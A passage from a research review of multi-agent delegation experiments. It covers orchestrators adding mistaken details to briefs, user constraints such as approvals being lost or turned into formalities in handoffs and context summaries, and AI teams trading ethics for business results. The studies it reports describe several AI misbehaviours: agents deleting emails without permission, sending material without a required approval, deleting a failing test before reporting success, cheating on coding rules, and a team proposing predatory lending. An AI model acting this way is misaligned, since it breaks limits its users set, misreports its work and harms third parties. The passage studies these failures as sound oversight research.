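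The score for a set of N questions is the average share of facts that the model got right:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ cᵢ/Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is the number of facts in question i and cᵢ the number of correct answers. Four correct years out of five give a question 0.8.

Search budgets grew with the number of facts, n. A single agent could make 2n searches and open 3n pages. An orchestrator could call subagents 2n times, and each subagent could search twice and open three pages. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages, while the delegated set-ups could make up to 20 searches and open up to 30 pages. The delegated budget was larger but less flexible, because a single agent could save searches on easy books and use them on a hard one, while no subagent could search more than twice.

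### Accuracy on older and recent facts

These are the averages over all models and kinds of fact:

| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Without tools, the models knew about half of the older facts and almost none of the recent ones, so the split worked as intended. Single agents did nearly as well on recent facts as on older ones. Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores on recent ones by 9 to 11 points.

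There are 32 combinations of model, kind of fact and period. Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 of them and better in 7. Forced delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the average owes a lot to a few large drops, most of them GPT-5's. These are some of the results on recent facts:

| Model and kind of fact | Single agent | Optional delegation | Forced delegation |
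|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDP growth | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, books | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b, books | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, books | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GDP growth | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-30B, books | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B, GDP growth | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 was the best single agent and lost the most from delegation, while Qwen, the weakest single agent in most of these comparisons, often gained. Qwen scored higher with forced delegation than as a single agent in 6 of 8 conditions. The gain was as much as 25 points on recent products, and its score on older Nobel laureates rose from 0.82 to 1.00. This is possibly because Qwen used the web less than any other model. Forced delegation makes each fact a separate task, which may keep such a model from doing too little work on each one.

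Optional delegation was meant to avoid unnecessary calls. When delegation was optional, orchestrators supplied 21 percent of the facts from memory, but these were sometimes wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and named the wrong author. Under forced delegation, it found the correct year, 2018.

The recent sets are small, with 20 questions about books and 12 about Nobel prizes, which cover 24 laureates in total. The GDP and product sets have 30 questions each, but the 120 slots in the recent GDP questions are filled by only 25 countries, and the 120 in the product questions by only 20 products. One difficult product can therefore lower the scores on several questions, so the published confidence intervals, which treat questions as independent, are probably too narrow. GPT-5's losses on recent books and GDP are large enough to remain clear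 with wider intervals, but Qwen's gains are less certain.

### Details the user never gave

To measure what orchestrators added, Stojanovska and colleagues had a judge model, gpt-5.6-luna, compare the first brief about each book with the original question. The judge recorded any added detail, even a correct one, that narrowed or changed which work the brief meant. The detail could be a medium such as "novel" or "film", an author, a date, or a rule such as choosing the most notable work with that title. For single agents, the judge examined the first search query about each book.

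The question was ambiguous because it asked for the release year "for each of the following" and listed titles without saying they were books. Any brief that named a medium therefore contained a guess, though often a useful one. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 named a medium in up to 98 percent of its briefs about older books. Orchestrators also added more to their briefs than single agents added to their search queries, for both older and recent books.

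The next table gives the percentage of added media that were correct:

| Model | Set-up | Older books | Recent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Single agent | 91 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 76 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Single agent | 58 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced delegation | 58 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Optional delegation | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | Forced delegation | 69 | 22 |
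| Qwen3-30B | Optional delegation | 81 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single agent | 99 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Forced delegation | 64 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional delegation | 70 | 0 |

These percentages cover only the briefs and queries that named a medium, so they don't measure the share of all briefs that were wrong. Claude's guesses about recent books were never right, but it still found about 80 percent of the release years when it delegated, so either it rarely guessed or its subagents often recovered from the wrong guesses.

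The author names that orchestrators added follow the same pattern. Under forced delegation, 95 percent of the authors GPT-5 named for older books were correct, but none of those it named for recent books were. It named authors much less often for recent books, which suggests that it could partly detect when it lacked the information, though it was less cautious about stating the medium.

GPT-5 was right about the medium of recent books 63 percent of the time as a single agent and at most 6 percent of the time as an orchestrator, although its training was the same in both roles. The order of events probably explains part of the difference. A single agent has usually read search results about the first two titles on a list before it first searches for the third, so it can tell that the list consists of books. An orchestrator may write all its briefs before seeing any results. Single agents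 also added fewer details, so they may have named a medium mainly when they had some reason to.

### The novel that became a song

One list included *The Night We Met*, meaning the novel by Jimenez (2026). The novel went on sale on 24 March 2026, almost 18 months after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. GPT-5 had learned of a very popular song with the same title by the American band Lord Huron, and it wrote a brief to find the year the song was first released.

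The subagent searched and replied that the song came out in 2015. This was correct for the brief it received but wrong for the user's question. If the orchestrator had asked for a source, the subagent would have supplied a genuine one.

The brief was well written by the usual standards. It named one work and its artist, and it specified the first release, which matters because the song appeared on an album two years before it became a single. But it gave no sign that the song was a guess. Wording such as "The user gave only the title, which may refer to the song by Lord Huron" would have let the subagent mention the novel.

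In another case, the subagent found the right work but still gave the wrong answer. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5's brief asked about "the most notable film or short film" with that exact title. Evidence of the novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results. The subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed this answer on to the user.

The subagent could have reported that it found a book but no film, but it did not know that the orchestrator had added the word "film". A single agent that makes the same wrong guess in a search query still has the user's question in its context, along with the results for the other titles. When a novel appears in the results, nothing in its instructions rules the novel out.

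Single agents also start from guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of their search queries. In every model, more than half of the queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When the agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time. They scored 25 to 40 points lower on questions that depended on events from the previous 90 days than on BrowseComp.

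Different tasks may explain why Fan and colleagues found that drop while the single agents in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment held steady. Fan and colleagues' questions require several steps and hide the name of the thing to look for, so an agent has to guess what to search for next. A question about a book's release year contains the title, and searching for that will often find the book. Single agents may do well on recent facts only when the question already contains good search terms.

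### Page errors that stayed with the subagent

GPT-5's largest drop, from 0.89 to 0.43 and 0.35, was on recent GDP figures. What happened when subagents could not open a page is a more likely cause than mistaken identity, because a country and a year leave much less room for misunderstanding than a title.

Websites often refuse automated visitors with a 403 (Forbidden) error. This happened on 13 percent of page visits by single agents, 17 percent under forced delegation and 20 percent under optional delegation. A further 3 to 5 percent of visits returned a page without usable text. For facts where at least one visit was refused, single agents found the right answer about 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. For pages without usable text, the figures were 60, 50 and 45 percent, in the same order.

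The paper gives an example of how an error can keep causing problems. An orchestrator told a subagent to take a GDP figure from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, so the subagent could not open the page, but its reply did not mention this. The orchestrator then sent more requests that hit the same block, because no subagent was told that the previous one had failed.

A single agent asked about four countries encounters the refusal when it looks up the first and can look elsewhere for the other three. It may also find one table that covers all four. The facts were therefore less independent than they seemed, because finding one could make the next easier to find.

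The orchestrator named the right source, since Stojanovska and colleagues took their correct values from the World Bank's database. But a correct detail in a brief can still do harm if it directs every subagent to a page that none of them can open. GPT-5 had little trouble with GDP growth in 2019, scoring 0.97 and 0.98 under delegation, perhaps because older figures appear on many other websites.

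The comparison of 73 with 54 and 52 percent is imperfect because the facts that led to refused visits differed between set-ups, and some may have been harder than others. But the difference is much larger than the overall gap between single agents and delegation, as we would expect if the lost error messages mattered.

Subagents also wasted some of their searches on repetition. The judge found that 11 percent of consecutive queries under delegation were the same search in different words, compared with 7 percent for single agents. Most of the increase came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8 to 19 percent. With only two searches per subagent, one repetition uses half the allowance.

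Orchestrators occasionally put several items into one brief, which left even less of the allowance for each item. gpt-oss-120b did this most often, in 2.7 percent of its briefs under forced delegation and 4.5 percent under optional delegation. One of its subagents had to find the release years of five books, apparently with the usual two searches and three page visits. Combining items violates the instruction to delegate one part at a time. Neither missing knowledge nor lost context explains it, so it looks like a skill failure.

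### Second requests and overruled answers

An orchestrator that receives an answer can use it, question it, or resend the task. Claude and Qwen more often questioned answers, while GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b more often resent the task without comment. GPT-5 did this for up to 54 percent of the tasks involving older GDP figures.

Across all models, orchestrators sent a task out again after 6.6 percent of answers about older facts and 8.6 percent of answers about recent ones. For correct answers alone, the rates were 6.4 and 8.8 percent, so whether an answer was right made almost no difference. The rates for correct answers should have been clearly lower if orchestrators could recognize doubtful answers, but they cannot tell a correct year from a wrong one without seeing the pages it came from. Asking again may be a sensible precaution, but here it was poorly targeted and added calls.

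Orchestrators were better at picking out wrong answers when they disagreed openly. They challenged about 3 percent of all answers but only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of correct ones, so most challenges concerned wrong answers. These figures include cases where the orchestrator expressed doubt but still used the answer, so it overruled correct answers even less often than it challenged them.

The orchestrator occasionally kept its own answer despite better evidence from the subagent. In one case, a gpt-oss-120b subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. In its reasoning, the orchestrator put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Yet only the subagent had web access, and the orchestrator's standing instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions. Such cases are too rare to explain much of the loss in accuracy.

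All of these rates depend on the judge model, which is newer than the models it judged. Three of the researchers checked a sample of its labels for repeated searches, and the labels matched their majority judgment 97 percent of the time. The paper describes no such check for the judge's labels of added details or challenged answers.

### Two attempts at repair

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems with additional instructions. The first, which they tested on books with Qwen and GPT-5, told agents not to repeat a search in different words. Qwen's share of repeated searches fell from 19.4 to 17.7 percent, but GPT-5's rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent, and neither model searched less.

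The second instruction told subagents to report every page they could not open, with its address. This should help if lost error messages are the problem. On recent GDP figures it had these effects:

| Model | Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

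GPT-5 improved by about as much as gpt-oss-120b declined, and even the improved scores are far below the 0.89 that a single GPT-5 agent scored. With 30 questions, changes of 8 or 9 points could be due to chance. The instruction also gave the orchestrator only part of the information it was missing. An orchestrator that is told a page is closed still has no information about what else the subagent read, and it still has to write a better brief in response.

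Neither repair dealt with added assumptions. Stojanovska and colleagues considered telling orchestrators to write briefs without any, but they expected this to do harm as well as good. An orchestrator that named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped its subagent find the right book, because the title alone was not specific enough. *The Night We Met* is not specific enough either, because it is also the title of a 2002 novel. A ban on added assumptions would remove the right author from briefs as well as the wrong song.

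Evidence from a simpler task supports a compromise. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) had two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, revise search queries before a search engine used them. In one method the model added a likely answer to the query, and in another it only rephrased the query. With Llama on ordinary web questions, adding an answer raised the quality of a keyword search by 4.0 points out of 100 when the model knew the subject and lowered it by 1.1 points when it did not. Rephrasing raised quality by 1.8 points when the model knew the subject and left it unchanged when it did not. An orchestrator could therefore gain from adding details to familiar items and passing on unfamiliar ones in the user's words, if it could tell them apart.

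Stojanovska and colleagues did not test attaching the user's question to each brief or having the orchestrator label its guesses. Either change would keep the correct author of *Sebring* in the brief, and a subagent that found only a novel called *The Calamity Club* would have a reason to report it.

### Ignorance or a priority

The experiment confirms that orchestrators put their own beliefs into briefs and present them as part of the task. The contrast between older and recent books suggests that the wrong beliefs come from ignorance. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's share of correct media fell from 93 percent for older books to 6 percent for recent ones, although the instructions and the kind of question were the same. The difference was whether GPT-5 could have known the books, so the pattern fits an added assumption better than an imposed priority.

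Asking about a song instead of a novel also served no obvious aim. The song was no easier to look up, and nobody rewarded the model for the answer.

The mistakes do lean towards works that the model already knew, but familiarity is enough to explain this. A model that has seen a title thousands of times as a song, and never as a novel, will take it to be a song. Abe and colleagues found a similar lean in the two older models, whose additions to an ambiguous query helped to find documents about its popular meanings but not its less popular ones.

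The orchestrator that wrote these briefs was ignorant and did not notice it. If it had noticed, it could have sent the bare title. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) studied whether models notice such gaps, using multiple-choice questions, half of them about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, searched the web for over 90 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the general ones. But both it and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did better when the question contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". They scored 0.83 to 0.85 with a hint and 0.57 to 0.58 without one, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is needed.

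A book title contains no such hint. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that rely on outdated facts. They do so when nothing in the request signals what needs checking, and they can only check the assumptions they think of. This would explain why orchestrators did not label the song as a guess, since GPT-5 probably did not recognize it as one.

A small change to the question would test this explanation further. If the user had written "the following books", an orchestrator that had only been mistaken should have stopped asking about songs and films. If it had continued, ignorance could not have been the reason. Stojanovska and colleagues did not include this condition, and none of their questions gave an orchestrator anything to gain from a particular answer. The results are therefore good evidence about where wrong details come from when a model has nothing to gain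 from them, but they do not show what an orchestrator would write if one of the user's conditions made the task harder to finish.

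## Experiments on constraints lost in handoffs

A condition such as "ask me before booking" makes a task harder to finish, and it can lose its effect even when a version of it remains in the text. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. In one of its examples, a coding agent starts with the rule "do not delete outside auth", which protects every folder except the one for login code. In the agent's memory, the rule later becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which still covers deletion but no longer protects any particular files.

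### What constraint drift means

Li and colleagues define drift as the loss of a constraint's operational force. A constraint has this force if it is available when the agent acts, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, and specific enough to check against what the action does. It must also be possible to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action. Drift can occur in memory, delegation, messages and tool calls, logging, or optimization for success. In delegation, for example, permission to inspect a configuration file can become permission to edit it.

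Constraint drift can occur even when the user stated the right rule and nobody tampered with it. This distinguishes it from a flawed goal, which aims the system at the wrong thing from the start, and from an attack, in which someone plants text to change what the system does. The boundary with flawed goals is not sharp, because the term "constraint drift" describes what happened to the constraint and leaves the cause open. Li and colleagues count an agent that deletes a failing test before reporting success as a case of drift, but the agent could equally be described as pursuing the wrong goal.

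In a replay of 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data, the final answer leaked data in 27.2 percent of runs, and messages between agents did so in 68.8 percent. Filtering final answers cut their leak rate to 2.9 percent but left the rate for messages unchanged. Checking every message and memory write as well cut internal leaks to 4.6 percent. This shows that a run can contain violations even when its final answer leaks nothing. However, the replay did not test delegation, and an agent that leaked data may have had the rule in its context and ignored it.

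### A missing approval becomes a formality

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks constraints as they pass from one agent to the next. In its main example, the task is to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline, but sharing the summary outside the company requires approval from a security review, which is missing.

A reviewer agent with access to the full record flags the missing approval as a blocker, an unresolved condition that forbids an action, and recommends requesting approval. A second agent then writes a handoff that tells the executor to send the summary and calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor sees this handoff and the goal, but not the company's policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send action anyway.

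A search of the handoff for the word "approval" would find it, so Sun and colleagues distinguish between mentioning a constraint and keeping it in force. They describe the state of a blocker as

z = (s, q, o, f)

where s is the stop status, q the unresolved prerequisite, o the owner (whoever has the authority to resolve it), and f the fallback, an action that is allowed in the meantime. For the Lisbon hotels, s would be "do not book", q the user's consent, o the user, and f a reply that lists the hotels and asks which one to book. A brief that says "the user likes to hear about bookings" still mentions the subject but has lost s. A subagent could follow it by booking first and reporting afterwards.

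A handoff is complete if all four parts are still recoverable from it:

C = r_s · r_q · r_o · r_f

Each r is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is missing, so one missing part makes C zero. But a handoff can contain all four parts and still present them as advice. Sun and colleagues therefore scored separately whether the handoff still forbade the action until the blocker was resolved. They also recorded whether the executor chose a forbidden action.

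### How often the constraint lost its force

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations: MiniMax-M2.7, two Qwen3.5 models, GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without thinking. The reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every episode, so any loss happened later. Permissions stayed the same throughout, and only the way the handoff presented the blocker varied. In the control conditions, the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged.

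These are the results for the controls and six of the ten other conditions:

| Condition | Change to the handoff | Constraint disabled | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct state | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Puts an existing plan before the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
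| Precedent substitution | Introduces a similar case or an exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Multihop compression | Shortens the record over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression with fixed fields | Shortens it but keeps the structure | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Multihop compression disabled more constraints than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One reason may be that a handoff could count as disabling a constraint because it left out the fallback, even if it still told the executor to stop. The executor's response also depended on how it read the handoff. Under its baseline policy, it treated the handoff as authoritative and stopped for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat, so an executor that sent the summary after reading about a "formality" was following its own instructions.

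A panel of five other models checked the scoring on 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. The majority judged the constraint disabled in 1.6 percent of handoffs designed to preserve it and in 90.4 percent of those that weakened it or repaired it only partly. The panel agreed much less with the original scoring on whether a handoff still named the owner.

### What the handoff writers had to do

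The experimental conditions themselves called for most of the weakening, so these rates don't describe ordinary handoffs. The appendix describes ownership deferral as "Delegate unresolved approval downstream", and the change under test as replacing a named duty with a discretionary check. It describes compression as summarizing into a shorter handoff. The paper gives one such line for each family of conditions and does not print the prompts, so it is unclear how strongly they pushed the writer to weaken the constraints.

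The 76.7 percent is therefore the share of handoffs in which the constraint lost its force when the condition called for deferral, not an estimate of how often orchestrators defer an approval. In the other 23.3 percent, the writers kept the approval binding anyway. The "normal handoff" condition disabled every constraint and led to forbidden actions in 54.2 percent of episodes. Despite its name, it does not measure normal practice, because it used two simulated steps and also differed from the control in framing and structure.

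The comparison between models has the same problem. Across all conditions, handoffs disabled the constraint in 16.2 percent of episodes with the larger Qwen model and 70.4 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking turned off. DeepSeek may be worse at preserving constraints, or it may follow an instruction to defer more closely.

The setting was also simpler than a real delegation. The tasks were synthetic, and the executor chose from a fixed list of actions. In the multihop condition, one model wrote all the steps in a single response, so no separate agents passed the text along. Sun and colleagues did repeat some conditions with agents in two real frameworks, and ownership deferral disabled the constraint in six of eight episodes in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph. These rates are close to the main result, but the sample is very small.

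### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and gave each to an executor twice. Without a repair, executors recognized the blocker in 6.2 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. When the researchers inserted all four parts of the blocker's state, recognition rose to 99.2 percent and forbidden actions fell to zero.

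A separate test added one part at a time to newly written handoffs from the same tasks:

| Added to the handoff | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Owner only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

Restating that approval was missing barely changed what executors did, while a label telling them to stop prevented every forbidden action. This is the clearest evidence that mentioning a constraint is not enough. But the stop label did not repair the rest of the record. By the strict score, 73.4 percent of the handoffs with only this label still counted as disabled. An agent reading one of them might stop correctly but be unable to tell who could lift the restriction.

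Besides restoring the missing information, the full repair updated the handoff's status fields and replaced its recommended action with the safe fallback, so executors also received a correct answer. The researchers could write this repair because they had the original record. A harness would need its own copy of the user's constraints to make the same repair.

The alternative is to keep the handoff as it is and change how the executor uses it. An instruction to check for visible authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and stricter versions reduced them to zero. These executors also saw the fallback among their options. The handoffs did not improve, and 95.3 percent still counted as disabled. This system would score almost perfectly on a test of final actions alone, even though another agent using the same handoff without the check could make the mistake that the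 first one avoided.

### Losses without an instruction to weaken anything

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) used instructions that were closer to neutral. Agents at a simulated bank checked customers for signs of money laundering, and the bank's rules determined when to freeze an account, escalate a case or let it proceed. Each agent writing a handoff was told that the recipient would see nothing else. It was asked for a summary or a report, which invites some condensing, but it was given no length limit and was not told to defer or play down anything.

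The study counted facts that one agent had discovered and another needed in order to apply a rule correctly. On cases where the fact had to cross two boundaries, these are the shares that the handoffs lost:

| Model | Single agent | Fixed pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

Even with such small counts, the difference between the models is large. Both models are old, so the results are consistent with a lack of skill that better models may overcome, but they don't show how current models perform. The models also handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so they struggled with the whole job. The scoring checked for set markers such as "dob_mismatch" (for a date of birth that does not match), so it may have missed facts that a handoff worded differently.

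Li and Wang measured the loss of facts, mostly in what subagents sent back. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the user's requirements as the orchestrator passed them to subagents. The orchestrator had to list exact quotations of every mandatory requirement, each with a rule that software could check. The software then signed the list to prevent later changes and compared the final decision with it.

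Even without an attacker, the final decision broke a requirement in 14.6 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 16.7 percent with gemma-4-12b. When the researchers gave the system a correct list in the Qwen runs, the remaining violations disappeared, so the errors came from the orchestrator's list. A signature only guarantees that nobody changed the list after the orchestrator wrote it. These are small models, and each request contained a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule, which may have caused some of the errors. But the models were explicitly told to pass on every requirement, so the failures look more like a lack of skill than a decision to leave something out.

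A stronger model may avoid such losses when its only job is to pass on a message. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested chains of agents told to reproduce a message faithfully. The strong model lost no information, while the weak one lost a substantial amount. Once an error had entered a chain of weak models, it survived in 83 to 100 percent of cases. The contrast with Sun and colleagues' 97.2 percent suggests that the number of handoffs matters less than each model's task and how well it can do it.

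None of these experiments measures how often a capable orchestrator drops one of the user's constraints when it writes an ordinary brief. The closest large-scale measurements come from summaries that an agent writes to free up its own context.

### Constraints lost before the orchestrator writes a brief

When a harness replaces an orchestrator's conversation with a summary, any rule missing from the summary will probably be missing from later briefs too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion. The user told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarized, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

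The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The rule was missing in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, and in another 47 where the agent happened to delete nothing, so checking only the agent's actions would have missed most of the losses. Restating the rule after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the rule would not remove this added assumption from the summary.

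In the larger tests, summaries kept an average of 17 percent of the constraints the researchers had inserted. Most of the models were small and open, but GPT-5.4-mini also did poorly on some material, keeping as few as 6.7 percent of constraints, though it kept up to 98 percent on other material. Length contributed to the losses. In one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90 percent of constraints at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000.

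Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on programming tasks that took hours. Each task prohibited copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work that was not original. The prompt for each summary included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex still left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

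Rules were lost more slowly than they would have been if each handoff had independently dropped the same share of those remaining. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, compared with about 2.9 expected at a constant rate of loss. As with a chain of briefs, this is probably because the same model keeps treating the same rules as important.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion, where a summary drops a rule, from dilution, where the rule is still in a long context but has less influence on what the model does. An orchestrator could therefore omit a rule from a brief even with the user's message still in its context. Restoring the message would fix a deletion but might not help with dilution.

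The writer may also fail to recognize what will matter later. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents passed short notes to their successors. With all six models, a chain of eight agents got only about as far as a single agent did after four rounds of its own experience. Having an agent that could read the full record write the same kind of note recovered most of the loss, so the format had room for the information that the original writer left out.

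### Clumsy wording or a preference for finishing

The sentence about a "formality" shortens the reviewer's finding and also adds a promise that the approval will come later, which nothing in the record supports. A clumsy summary would more likely leave the approval out, so at first the sentence seems to come from a writer that favors finishing the task.

But this preference may have come from the experiment. The appendix lists a case about a redacted vendor summary under plan assimilation, the condition that puts a plan or deadline before the blocker. A writer with no aim of its own could call the approval a formality to fit it into the plan it had received. The example shows how a handoff can override a constraint, but it is weak evidence that the priority came from the model.

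Salle and colleagues provide better evidence that models lose some kinds of constraints more than others, because nobody asked their models to weaken anything. They examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2 percent of the constraints on what to build, 35.9 percent of those on how to work, and 36.8 percent of those on what not to do or touch. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent needs to know what to build, but it can continue without knowing what is prohibited.

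Such a habit would look much like a preference for finishing, but the results of Li and Wang's paired cases and of Wang and colleagues' attempt to store constraints separately make a hidden aim less likely.

In one kind of case that Li and Wang tested, the handoff had to include a sign of risk that required escalation. In the other kind, it had to include evidence that cleared the customer, so that the case could proceed. With Qwen2.5-32B as orchestrator and subagents, handoffs lost the sign of risk in 8 of 10 cases and the clearing evidence in 14 of 16. A model that favored approving customers should have kept the clearing evidence more often than the sign of risk, so the results suggest poor judgment about what mattered, at least in this model.

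Wang and colleagues added a separate step that extracted the user's constraints and attached them to the summary. This step retained over 90 percent of the constraints without any change to the model that wrote the summary. The losses therefore seem to come largely from using one text to describe both the task and its constraints. Builders could likewise have the harness attach a list of the user's constraints to each brief.

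In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, however, agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so losing the rules could not have caused the cheating to start. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in its summary. The omission would then be closer to an imposed priority, but they did not test this explanation.

A fairer experiment would include approvals that had already been granted as well as missing ones. A clumsy writer would probably sometimes turn a granted approval into an open question, while a writer biased towards finishing the task would mostly treat missing approvals as granted. Sun and colleagues propose a related test, in which some records justify changing an earlier judgment and others do not.

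## Experiments in which business goals compete with ethics

A task can show which of two aims a model prefers only if the aims conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, wrote twelve tasks in which a client could do better by harming someone. They gave each task to single agents and to teams running on the same model. With some Claude models, the teams did more for the client's business than the single agents did, but less to avoid the harm. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

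### The teams and their tasks

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Each begins with a client's request and resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The agents act as managers, specialists and interns, and email each other at every turn. A research director might oversee the agents that gather information while a specialist analyzes costs and an intern searches the web. A communication director writes the final proposal. The researchers wrote the role descriptions, so an agent may have a narrow view of the job before any manager briefs it.

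The two software tasks involve delegation in a stricter sense. A project manager, the orchestrator, reads the product requirements, splits the work and writes a ticket for each part. Coding agents do the work in a shared set of files, then ask another coding agent to approve it. The coding agents exchange no messages apart from these approvals. One product recommends news articles, and the other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

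To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single consultant a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing. They also allowed the single coding agent more iterations.

### How the scores work

The researchers tested the software by running each finished program on new data. They counted views and misinformation for the news product, and costs and missed sepsis cases for the medical one. For the consultancy, seven judge models rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric covers qualities such as innovation, savings and speed. The ethics rubric has eight parts adapted from Claude's constitution, including discrimination, dignity and privacy. The researchers then converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

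The business score also depends on whether a proposal addresses the client's problem or switches to an easier or more ethical one. An agent that declines a harmful request and offers a fairer plan therefore loses business points by definition, so part of the conflict between the two scores comes from how the rubric is written.

The drop in ethics is more robust. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a sample of 74 proposals. However, only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethicists. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored high on ethics, but excluding refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale.

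The largest differences came from requests such as a bank's request to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. The bank noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept refinancing or paid late fees. In the printed example, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and clearer fees. The team proposed finding postal areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also planned paperwork to defend this to regulators. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that on this task the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

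### Results by model

The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, from 15 runs of each consultancy task and 50 of each software task.

| Task | Model | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.550 | −0.483 |
| Consultancy | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.087 | −0.142 |
| News recommender | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
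| Sepsis treatment | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.163 | −0.154 |
| Sepsis treatment | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news recommender task, single agents and teams both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

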